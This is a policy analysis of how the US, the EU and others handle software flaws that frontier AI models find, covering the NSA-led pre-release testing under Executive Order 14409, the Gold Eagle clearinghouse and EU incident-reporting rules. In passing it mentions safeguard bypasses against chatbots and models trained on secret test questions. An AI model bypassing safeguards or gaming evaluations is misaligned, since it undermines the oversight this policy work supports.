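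Five of the order's provisions mention CISA, but none mention CAISI. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, told a conference "you'll see us all over that executive order", Cybersecurity Dive reported. He promised directives on vulnerability management, and CISA issued its patching directive that month. Helping thousands of small hospitals and utilities is a much larger task than issuing a directive, and the order provides no new money for it. Agencies would have to rely on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service.

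### How section 3 is meant to work

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to design a testing process. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST). CAISI could therefore contribute only if NIST brought it in.

The agencies first have to develop a classified way of measuring a model's advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number or public definition. Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting several officials, including the national cyber director and the director of CISA. That phrase could refer to the threshold, decisions about individual models, or both. This shorter list of officials doesn't include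 NIST, although it does include "other representatives" of the Department of War.

A developer can then join a voluntary framework and ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also work together to choose those partners, which would get early access to help secure critical infrastructure. The order explicitly creates no licence or permit that a developer must obtain before releasing a model.

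The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking companies to share previews before public release, which is true but could lead readers to misunderstand the 30 days. Had section 3 applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model for up to 30 days before the first outside organisations did.

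The order offers access to "the Federal Government" without specifying which agencies get it, so it still might not have helped CISA, which was late to get Mythos. CISA helped design the process and has a say in the NSA's decision, which puts it in a stronger position than in April, but it has no written right to run the model.

Thirty days should be enough to run tests that already exist. AISI's Zero Energy runs took hours or days, but building the range took five months. If a new model has an ability nobody has prepared a test for, a month may not be long enough to measure it.

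The published order also leaves a gap between its two main parts. Suppose NSA testers are using an unreleased model and it finds an unknown flaw in a commercial firewall. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse that could verify the flaw and arrange a fix, but Section 3 does not require the testers to report it there. Section 3 requires suitable confidentiality and non-disclosure terms for access to the model, and the tests are classified. The unpublished framework may cover reporting. If it does not, testers will have to decide case by case whether to report flaws, and the NSA has an intelligence interest in those decisions.

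### Who should set the threshold?

It makes sense to put the NSA in charge of these tests because its staff know which skills a serious intrusion requires and can compare a model's performance with attacks that are never made public. It also makes sense to keep the test questions secret. Developers could otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would no longer be a good measure of its skills.

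The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the order's goals but objects to the concentration of authority. On its reading, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models would be released without the government getting early access. If it is too low, the agencies could spend their limited time on models that don't need their attention.

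The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings, their staff already work with the agencies, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that another layer of assessment would take time and resources.

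Two of the suggested centres would be especially useful for vulnerability management: Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, and MITRE, which runs the CVE scheme. Assessors there would have colleagues who know how to handle flaws in other organisations' products. But they would be less independent of government, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already funds much of their work. They could catch technical errors but might be slower to challenge a decision the NSA felt strongly about.

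The federation's other proposal, which is easier to carry out, is for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A water company currently has no public way to know whether or how it could qualify for early access. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the tests, and it would give NIST a defined job instead of a right to be consulted.

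Both proposals have the weakness that participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also noted that participating companies may face probing questions about their models, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target. The export controls on Anthropic's models, which came ten days after Trump signed the order, also give companies reason to wonder whether participation would stay voluntary if the government disliked what it found.

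National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on June 5, gave the NSA a role in protecting the systems that AI models run on, in addition to its role in testing the models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support.

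### The August deadline, and what was left for CAISI

By the White House's account, the agencies met the deadline of Saturday, August 1. It said on Monday, August 3, that the voluntary framework was complete. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that a staff-level meeting would follow the next day. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House did not publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

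*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the announcement also left out when companies would start using the framework. The deadline was for designing a process, so a finished document would meet it even if nobody had yet tested a model. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell which agencies get access, whether CAISI takes part in the tests or what happens to the flaws testers find.

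CAISI continued its existing work when the order took effect. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers, assessed Kimi K3 with AISI in July, and was reportedly due to go on testing models even without public reports. NIST was also expanding its own measurement of AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

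CAISI's role in decisions about dangerous cyber abilities changed. It can test models under its own agreements, but the NSA makes the official designation. CAISI's results might feed into that decision through NIST, informal contacts or the senior staff whom the White House planned to move into its own offices in October. None of these routes is as dependable as chairing TRAINS was. If CAISI and the NSA-led group test the same unreleased model separately, its developer would also have to support two sets of government testers in the same few weeks.

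### A White House task force without CISA

On October 4, days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The task force has four leaders, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

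*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the wider membership includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. These reports name neither the commerce secretary nor the homeland security secretary, whose departments house CAISI and CISA respectively, so both bodies appear to lack direct representation, though the reports may not list every member.

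The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. That period began when it adopted its charter on October 15, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It ends on about February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models. Bloomberg reported, based on a White House account, that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

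Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the executives' accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to report incidents. This gives the task force some senior cyber expertise and a possible source of new information, but the people in charge of the working group and the reporting system are in the White House, the intelligence community and the Pentagon.

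In June, Andersen said CISA would have "a foot in every single one" of the government's main areas of AI security work. But the day after the announcement, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "nowhere to be seen". Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who said that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

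The experts' concern is plausible because Trump told the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, and CISA already does much of that work. A utility with 12 employees may know its regional CISA adviser but is unlikely to know anyone in Clayton's office. But a temporary group that writes a report can consult CISA without making it a member. CISA's absence would do more harm if the group began to design reporting channels itself.

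At a meeting on November 12, Trump's AI task force considered how to encourage infrastructure providers to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) lists banking, energy and emergency services among the sectors concerned. Almost two years earlier, CISA's playbook had offered AI companies a similar arrangement, with a checklist, an address and legal protections.

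Those protections were in doubt because the 2015 information-sharing law was due to expire in December 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Congress had already let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. If it lapses again, a bank that reports an AI-powered attack will not have the law's protection for anything it shares after the lapse. The task force can recommend a replacement, but only Congress can restore the law, and the task force's report is due two months after the law expires.

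## Can the US clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities work?

Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. Its job is to take in reports, remove duplicates, rank the rest and get the flaws fixed. It could plausibly help rank flaws and get fixes to power companies, hospitals and banks, but it has little chance of controlling who scans which software. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it has helped, because the government appears to have published no results as of early December 2026.

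### Who runs Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and gave its secretary 30 days, until July 2, to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The section does not name NIST or CAISI, although Section 3, on testing models before release, requires the agencies to consult NIST. The drafters therefore seem to have thought of fixing flaws as separate from testing models.

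Gold Eagle launched on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) credited the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, and said the program was already taking in and ranking flaws. The White House gave no numbers and named no companies, though Anthropic has said it will take part.

Under the order, the clearinghouse should keep different teams from scanning the same code, which officials call "deconflicting", find and confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches, starting with the most urgent. A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Mythos, would do some of the searching, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Much of the work will concern open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and many commercial products contain.

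### The path of a report

Suppose engineers at a power company use a frontier model to check an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that a specially made file can take over any program that opens it. A few days later, a bank's security team finds the same vulnerability using a different model.

Both teams can report it through VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. Anyone can use it, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains how to open an account anonymously. VINCE existed before the launch, although some coverage of the launch described it as new.

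Officials have described the relationship between Gold Eagle and VINCE in two slightly different ways. In July the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, presented VINCE as the core of the clearinghouse. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarises CISA's fact sheet of August 14, which describes Gold Eagle as an extra channel for handling AI-assisted reports in bulk. According to the fact sheet, reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, and people with "traditional" reports should keep using VINCE directly. The two accounts are compatible if Gold Eagle filters AI-assisted reports before they reach VINCE. But the power company, with a single flaw found by a model, could reasonably use either route.

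Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which hosts VINCE, told Cybersecurity Dive that the platform would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before delivering them to CERT/CC. The government has not explained which models do this, how often they make mistakes or whether a person reviews the reports they reject. Wrongly rejecting a report is the worst mistake here, because the flaw stays unfixed while its finder assumes someone is dealing with it.

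The next step is to remove duplicates. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides from April, shows that analysts on CISA's disclosure team were already checking each report against existing CVE records and old cases before opening a new case. That works when somebody has already recorded the flaw, but the power company and the bank have both found something unpublished, and their models may describe the same faulty line of code in different words. The software therefore has to compare new reports with each other. If it merges two different flaws that look alike, one of them may never get a patch.

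Ordinarily, CISA's analysts ask the software's maker to validate the finding, and a laboratory assesses the technical impact if necessary. Gold Eagle is supposed to deliver flaws that someone has already validated, which would spare the library's volunteers a lot of work. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said a team of government and industry engineers would then triage, rank and help fix the flaws. The official did not say how many engineers there were or who employed them.

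The method for ranking vulnerabilities is also unknown. CERT/CC maintains Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, the decision tree that CISA recommends to software makers, so it would be the natural choice.

The confirmed flaw then goes to CERT/CC for possible disclosure. The ordinary disclosure process then applies to the library's maintainers, but the process for everyone else is much less clear. In July, officials were still building a way to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaks. They have not announced that it is finished, or said whether a hospital that uses the library would learn of the flaw before the public.

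### Too few analysts, and the wrong department

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme this large. Without more money, reports could sit in VINCE for weeks or months. The government's answer is automation, which would show analysts only the cases worth opening.

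That answer would be stronger if most AI-generated reports were false. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thinks worries about validation are "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. If he is right, automation can discard duplicates but not much else. For each remaining case, someone has to find the maintainers, agree on a date and follow up on the patch. The White House said Gold Eagle relies on the government's existing resources, so CERT/CC may be getting the extra cases without extra people.

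The choice of the Treasury also drew criticism. Moussouris said that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has no such relationships and no mission to coordinate the handling of flaws. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws. He would rather the government rebuild CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff.

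One argument for putting the Treasury in charge is that it already deals with large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA says it also helps run the clearinghouse, and researchers who report flaws will deal with VINCE and CERT/CC whichever agency is in charge. The Treasury's inexperience therefore probably does little harm to individual cases. It matters more for decisions about priorities and money, because a department that thinks first of banks could neglect other sectors, such as water utilities.

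The Treasury's security record won't help it win companies' trust. Raw Story's *'Absolutely terrifying' mindset running Treasury tech laid bare by massive hack* (2026) relayed two political commentators' criticism of the department's chief information officer over a breach in November. Raw Story is partisan, and there is no known link between the breach and Gold Eagle, whose reports are stored on a platform at Carnegie Mellon. But a company deciding whether to share its unfixed flaws may not distinguish between that platform and the Treasury's systems.

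### Will companies report what they find?

Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies have seen little detail about how the government would protect them if they reported flaws. He thought they might hesitate most to report flaws that don't yet have a fix, which are the ones a clearinghouse needs. A cybersecurity lawyer similarly warned banks in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that reporting flaws could expose them to regulators or lawsuits.

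Voluntary participation undermines the plan to coordinate scanning in particular. Moussouris pointed out that independent researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like and reporting to the maintainers. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. That goal is modest, but the government can achieve it by directing its own staff.

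Partial participation is less of a problem for the other jobs. Lorenc expects people to turn to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination. The bug in the compression library needs it because the bug affects thousands of organisations that its finders could never contact, whereas someone who finds a bug in one company's payroll program can report it directly to that company. On this view, Gold Eagle could miss most flaws and still be useful, provided it hears about the few that affect many essential services at once.

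### One database full of unfixed flaws

A clearinghouse that works well will hold details of many serious, unfixed flaws, which would make it a target for criminals and foreign governments. If they broke into VINCE, they could, in Moussouris's words, "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of attacking a thousand projects separately.

The known plans address only part of this risk. The distribution system that officials described in July is meant to prevent leaks as flaws go out to affected organisations, but it does not protect the database itself from a break-in. VINCE held unpatched flaws long before Gold Eagle, but the danger grows with the number of reports and the time each one waits, so the shortage of analysts makes it worse. One partial remedy would be to store the working demonstration of a flaw separately from the report and delete the demonstration once the maker has reproduced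 the flaw.

Some companies may also worry about who is authorized to read their reports. The Treasury secretary must consult the NSA, which could use an unfixed flaw for spying. Officials have not publicly explained whether the NSA can see reports before a patch exists, or whether a flaw sent to Gold Eagle could enter the government's process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. A clear promise to send every reported flaw to the maker of the affected software would limit the NSA's use of those flaws, but it would probably bring in more reports than any improvement to the clearinghouse's software.

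### Akrites, Lightwell and Athena

By the time the White House announced Gold Eagle, companies had begun building their own clearinghouses. The Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, created Akrites to help open-source developers find and handle flaws. Chainguard started Athena, which also focuses on open source, with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell. Cybersecurity Dive noted that Akrites and Athena involve frontier AI companies and members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives them access to the strongest models and to many of the people who fix code.

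Stamos concluded that the private sector was doing "a great job" and that the government did not need to step in. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at Homeland Security, also questioned why the country needed a separate clearinghouse instead of more resources for the existing ones. Another clearinghouse could add to the duplication that Gold Eagle is supposed to end. If the finder of the compression flaw reports it to Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle, three teams may each spend a day confirming it, and the maintainers may get three messages about one bug.

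CISA responds that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the projects will cooperate and imagines a flowchart showing whom to tell in what order. No such flowchart seems to exist yet. A simple version could direct reports of open-source flaws to an industry project first, and involve Gold Eagle when essential services depend on the code or nobody is maintaining it. The projects would also need to share at least a fingerprint of each report, so that each could check for duplicates without storing details of the others' unfixed flaws.

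### What the government can do that companies can't

Even among the sceptics Cybersecurity Dive interviewed, most saw some value in the later steps, ranking flaws and telling people about fixes. A company can work out how badly a flaw could damage its own product, but it usually doesn't know that a foreign intelligence service has been breaking into water utilities that month, or which industry a ransomware gang has moved on to. The government often does, and could use that knowledge to tell developers which of fifty serious flaws to fix first.

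The clearinghouse can also reach people whom software makers can't. After researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, in 2021, CISA and companies spent months finding the products that contained it. Many operators didn't know they had it. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thought small operators such as local governments would gain the most from shared information because they can't look for these flaws themselves. Some industrial machines can't be patched, so their owners need advice on other ways to reduce the risk, such as disconnecting the machines from the office network.

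A clearinghouse could also check and publicise patches that users write for old software. Users sometimes write these when the developers no longer support a version, but hardly anyone else hears about them.

Speed matters because attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant reported that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. Cybersecurity Dive describes this as a fall in "time-to-exploit", which Mandiant has generally measured as the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. The average used to be positive because attackers mostly waited for the patch and studied it, but it is now minus seven.

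The figure covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, a small and unusually dangerous share of the total, and a few that attackers exploited secretly for months can pull the average down sharply. It predates the release of Mythos Preview in April, so it can't reflect the surge in flaws that followed. It also doesn't measure how long customers take to install a patch. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reported that this delay is often much longer and that attackers continue to exploit older flaws.

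The two delays require different help. In the week before a patch exists, spreading patches faster cannot protect a hospital, so the clearinghouse would have to find the flaw before attackers do or send out a temporary defence. After the patch appears, the problem is persuading thousands of busy administrators to install it, and a trusted government warning is probably more useful for that than another scanning tool.

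### The law that protects companies that report

The administration based Gold Eagle on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which CISA's playbook also relied on to protect companies from lawsuits, regulators and freedom of information requests. The law also protects rivals from antitrust claims when they meet to discuss flaws.

A flaw like the one in the compression library should qualify as a "cyber threat indicator", since the law's list of indicators includes security vulnerabilities. A patch or workaround can count as a defensive measure. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), said companies will want protection both when they send such information to Gold Eagle and when they apply a fix from it. It advised companies unsure whether the law fully covers these activities to ask their lawyers about contract terms that could fill the gap.

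Uncertain liability protection is one reason the clearinghouse may not work. Sharing information with the federal government normally brings liability protection when it goes through Homeland Security's official process, but Gold Eagle belongs to the Treasury and receives reports through VINCE, a platform hosted by a university. CISA's sponsorship of VINCE may mean these reports are protected, but a cautious bank would want that in writing. The law protects the act of sharing, but it probably wouldn't protect a bank from a customer who sued because the bank knew about a flaw and left it unfixed for six months.

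These questions will not matter in practice if the law expires. Congress has renewed it only for short periods, most recently in a stopgap funding bill that moved the deadline from September 30 to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The administration wants a ten-year renewal. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

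Congress had not renewed the law by December 8, three days before the deadline. That day, the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund the government until March 19 and also extend the law (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A longer renewal may be easier in 2027 because Paul is leaving the chair.

If the law lapsed, Gold Eagle could keep operating, because researchers could still report flaws through VINCE, as they did before the executive order. But a senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. A lapse would mainly hurt the companies with the most to lose from a lawsuit. Repeated short extensions do some of the same harm, because a company's lawyers have little reason to approve a permanent reporting arrangement when its legal basis may expire in three months.

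### Nothing to measure it by

Moussouris urged the government in August to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". If the government recorded one, it has not published it. It also does not appear to have released a count of reports, confirmed flaws or patches since then.

A total count of reports would not be very informative anyway, because it would not show whether any flaws were fixed. More useful figures would be the share of reports that were duplicates, the median time from a report to the maker's first notice, and the median time from that notice to a patch. None of these would reveal an unfixed flaw. CERT/CC should already have most of the dates in VINCE for cases that predate Gold Eagle, so it could still calculate a baseline.

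### Where an AI safety institute could help

CAISI has no formal place in Gold Eagle, but the Treasury secretary could invite it without a new order, because section 2(d) only lists the officials the secretary must consult. CAISI's potential contribution varies a good deal from step to step.

At intake, CAISI could warn CERT/CC to expect more reports. For example, if CAISI's testers found that an unreleased model discovers three times as many real flaws as the last one, CERT/CC could prepare for a surge of reports in the weeks after release. The warning need not reveal anything else about the model. CAISI could also report any flaws its tests find in real products.

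CAISI could do more for the automated sorting. It routinely measures how well AI models perform, and the government has told the public nothing about the accuracy of the models that sort these reports. CAISI could give them several hundred old reports, some valid and some not, and count how many real flaws they reject. It could also test whether they recognize duplicates by including pairs of reports that describe the same flaw in different words. CAISI would need to repeat the tests whenever a model changed.

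CAISI would add less to validation, which mostly requires engineers who know the software, or to disclosure, where CERT/CC has nearly four decades of experience. It could add more when a report concerns an AI model's own behaviour, such as a safeguard bypass. CERT/CC has handled bypasses before, but CAISI could judge how dangerous one is in a way that a software coordinator can't.

CAISI would probably contribute most by helping to rank vulnerabilities by urgency. How urgently the maintainers must fix the compression library depends partly on how soon an attacker will find the same flaw. CAISI already tests open-weight models, and it could point several of them at the faulty code. If a free model finds the flaw in an hour, the maintainers should assume that attackers will too, and CERT/CC should keep the embargo short. If only the strongest unreleased model finds it, after days of searching,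 the maintainers can take longer over a good patch. A failed search would not prove that attackers can't find the flaw, since they may have better tools or more patience, but it would be better evidence than a severity score, which doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find.

Once the patch is ready, CAISI could run a similar test to measure how long a widely available model takes to turn it into a working attack. CISA could then tell hospitals whether they have days or hours to install the patch. With its small budget, CAISI couldn't test every flaw this way, but it could test the handful each week that threaten many essential services at once.

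## How do the EU, France and Japan divide the work?

The United States asks companies to report flaws to Gold Eagle voluntarily. The EU requires some reports, but under two laws that send them to different recipients, and a company hit by one attack may have to report under both. France is bound by both laws and has also put its AI evaluators and its cybersecurity agency into a shared institute. Japan houses its AI Safety Institute in the agency that receives reports of software flaws.

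### Incidents involving the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 basic calculations. These developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that evaluates advanced models and enforces the rules on them. They must also tell national authorities "as appropriate".

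Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

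The Act gives these developers no fixed number of days. The deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A developer that signs the Code promises a first report within:

- two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
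- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. An analysis of the root cause, including any safeguard bypass, can come later. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

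The reporting duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025. The law firm act legal pointed out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

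Developers do not have to report a safeguard bypass alone by this route. The bypass that worked on eight companies' chatbots would have reached the AI Office as a serious incident only if someone had used it to cause one of the listed harms. The AI Office would learn about dangerous bypasses earlier if developers had to report them before anyone got hurt, but it would need people to read the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said in July 2025 that the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff.

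### Exploited flaws in products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, which it calls "products with digital elements". Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that most of the law's other requirements do not apply until December 2027.

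According to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. If a model like Mythos finds a thousand flaws in a test, this rule requires manufacturers to report only those that attackers have used.

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in its product is being exploited, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA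 and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That CSIRT passes it to the CSIRTs in other EU countries where the product is available.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says a customer complaint, a message from a distributor or a news report can start the 24 hours, even without any investigation by the manufacturer. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but they must report any they learn of, even in products they stopped supporting years ago.

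While the law was being negotiated in 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against its 24-hour deadline for telling governments about unpatched flaws. They feared that the information would leak or that intelligence agencies would use the flaws. The final law kept the deadline but lets the CSIRT that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries on justified security grounds, for example if a patch is two days away and an early leak would invite more attacks. The specialists' concern is legitimate, but the law limits the danger by covering only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about.

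### Flaws nobody has exploited yet

For other flaws, the EU relies on coordinated disclosure under the NIS2 Directive, its general cybersecurity law. Article 12 requires each country to name one CSIRT as coordinator. The coordinator does much the same job as CERT/CC in the United States, and people can report vulnerabilities to it anonymously. ENISA also runs a European vulnerability database under the same article.

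The coordinators named under NIS2 also receive the compulsory reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. This is sensible because the same team can connect related reports and already knows whom to call. For example, a researcher may report an unexploited flaw to the Dutch team in March. If attacks begin in April, the manufacturer must tell the same team, provided its main EU establishment is in the Netherlands.

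The AI Office has no special role in this arrangement. If its evaluators found a flaw in a commercial firewall while testing a model, they could report it to a national coordinator, as any researcher could, but Article 12 doesn't require them to.

NIS2 also requires many essential organisations, such as hospitals and power companies, to report significant incidents on their networks to a CSIRT or another competent authority. An attack through a flawed product can therefore produce one report from the manufacturer and another from each organisation the attacker broke into.

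### One attack, several reports

Suppose an AI developer with its main EU office in Dublin has signed the Code. It sells a program that hospitals install on their own servers to run one of its most capable models. The model's weights arrive encrypted, and the program decrypts them in the server's memory.

At 10 a.m. on Monday, November 2, 2026, a Spanish hospital sends the developer logs showing that an intruder used an unknown flaw in the program to run commands on its server. On Wednesday the developer discovers that the intruder also copied the unlocked weights. It releases a patch on November 10.

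| Report from the developer | Recipient | Deadline | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of the exploited flaw | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | Tuesday, November 3, 10 a.m. |
| Full notification of the flaw | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | 72 hours after learning of the exploitation | Thursday, November 5, 10 a.m. |
| First report on the weights | AI Office and, as applicable, national AI authorities | Five days after learning of the model's involvement | Monday, November 9, or possibly Saturday, November 7 |
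| Final report on the flaw | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | 14 days after a remedy is available | Tuesday, November 24 |
| Update on the weights | AI Office and, as applicable, national AI authorities | At least every four weeks until resolved | Monday, December 7, if the first report went in on November 9 |
| Final report on the weights | AI Office and, as applicable, national AI authorities | 60 days after the incident is resolved | Depends on when the incident counts as resolved |

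The developer must also tell affected customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If NIS2 covers the hospital and the incident is significant, the hospital must send the Spanish authorities its own early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the intruder saw patient records, the hospital may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

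By Thursday morning the Irish CSIRT and ENISA know about the flaw, but the rules on exploited flaws don't specifically require anyone to report whether the intruder took any weights. The AI Office learns about the weights some days later. It can judge what a criminal could do with the stolen model, but it has no list of hospitals to warn.

They would also judge the urgency differently. For the CSIRT, each unpatched hospital is another possible victim, so a quick patch prevents most of the remaining harm. But a patch can't recover the weights the intruder copied, so for the AI Office much of the harm has already been done. If the AI Office heard on Monday that someone was attacking servers that held unlocked weights, it could ask the developer to have other customers disconnect their servers before another intruder got in.

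Neither reporting article requires the recipients to forward such a report to each other. The AI Act's reference to national authorities doesn't include CSIRTs by default. According to Springlex, the term legally means a notifying authority or a market surveillance authority, the bodies that supervise product rules. A country can still give one agency both the CSIRT and market surveillance roles. Italy's national cybersecurity agency houses the Italian CSIRT and is also a market surveillance authority for AI.

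### Where the law leaves doubt

The report on the stolen weights has the weakest legal basis. The AI Act's list of harms does not mention model theft, but the Code covers it, along with any unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, even if nobody moves them. A developer that has signed the Code has therefore promised to report the theft. One that has not signed is still bound by the Act, but it could argue that nobody has yet suffered a listed harm. The AI Office could answer that losing such a valuable trade secret is serious harm to property, though that seems a strained way to describe the danger.

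Official guidance has not settled this. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* says the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents concerned AI systems in high-risk uses. The firm's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the draft did not address the separate duty for the most capable models.

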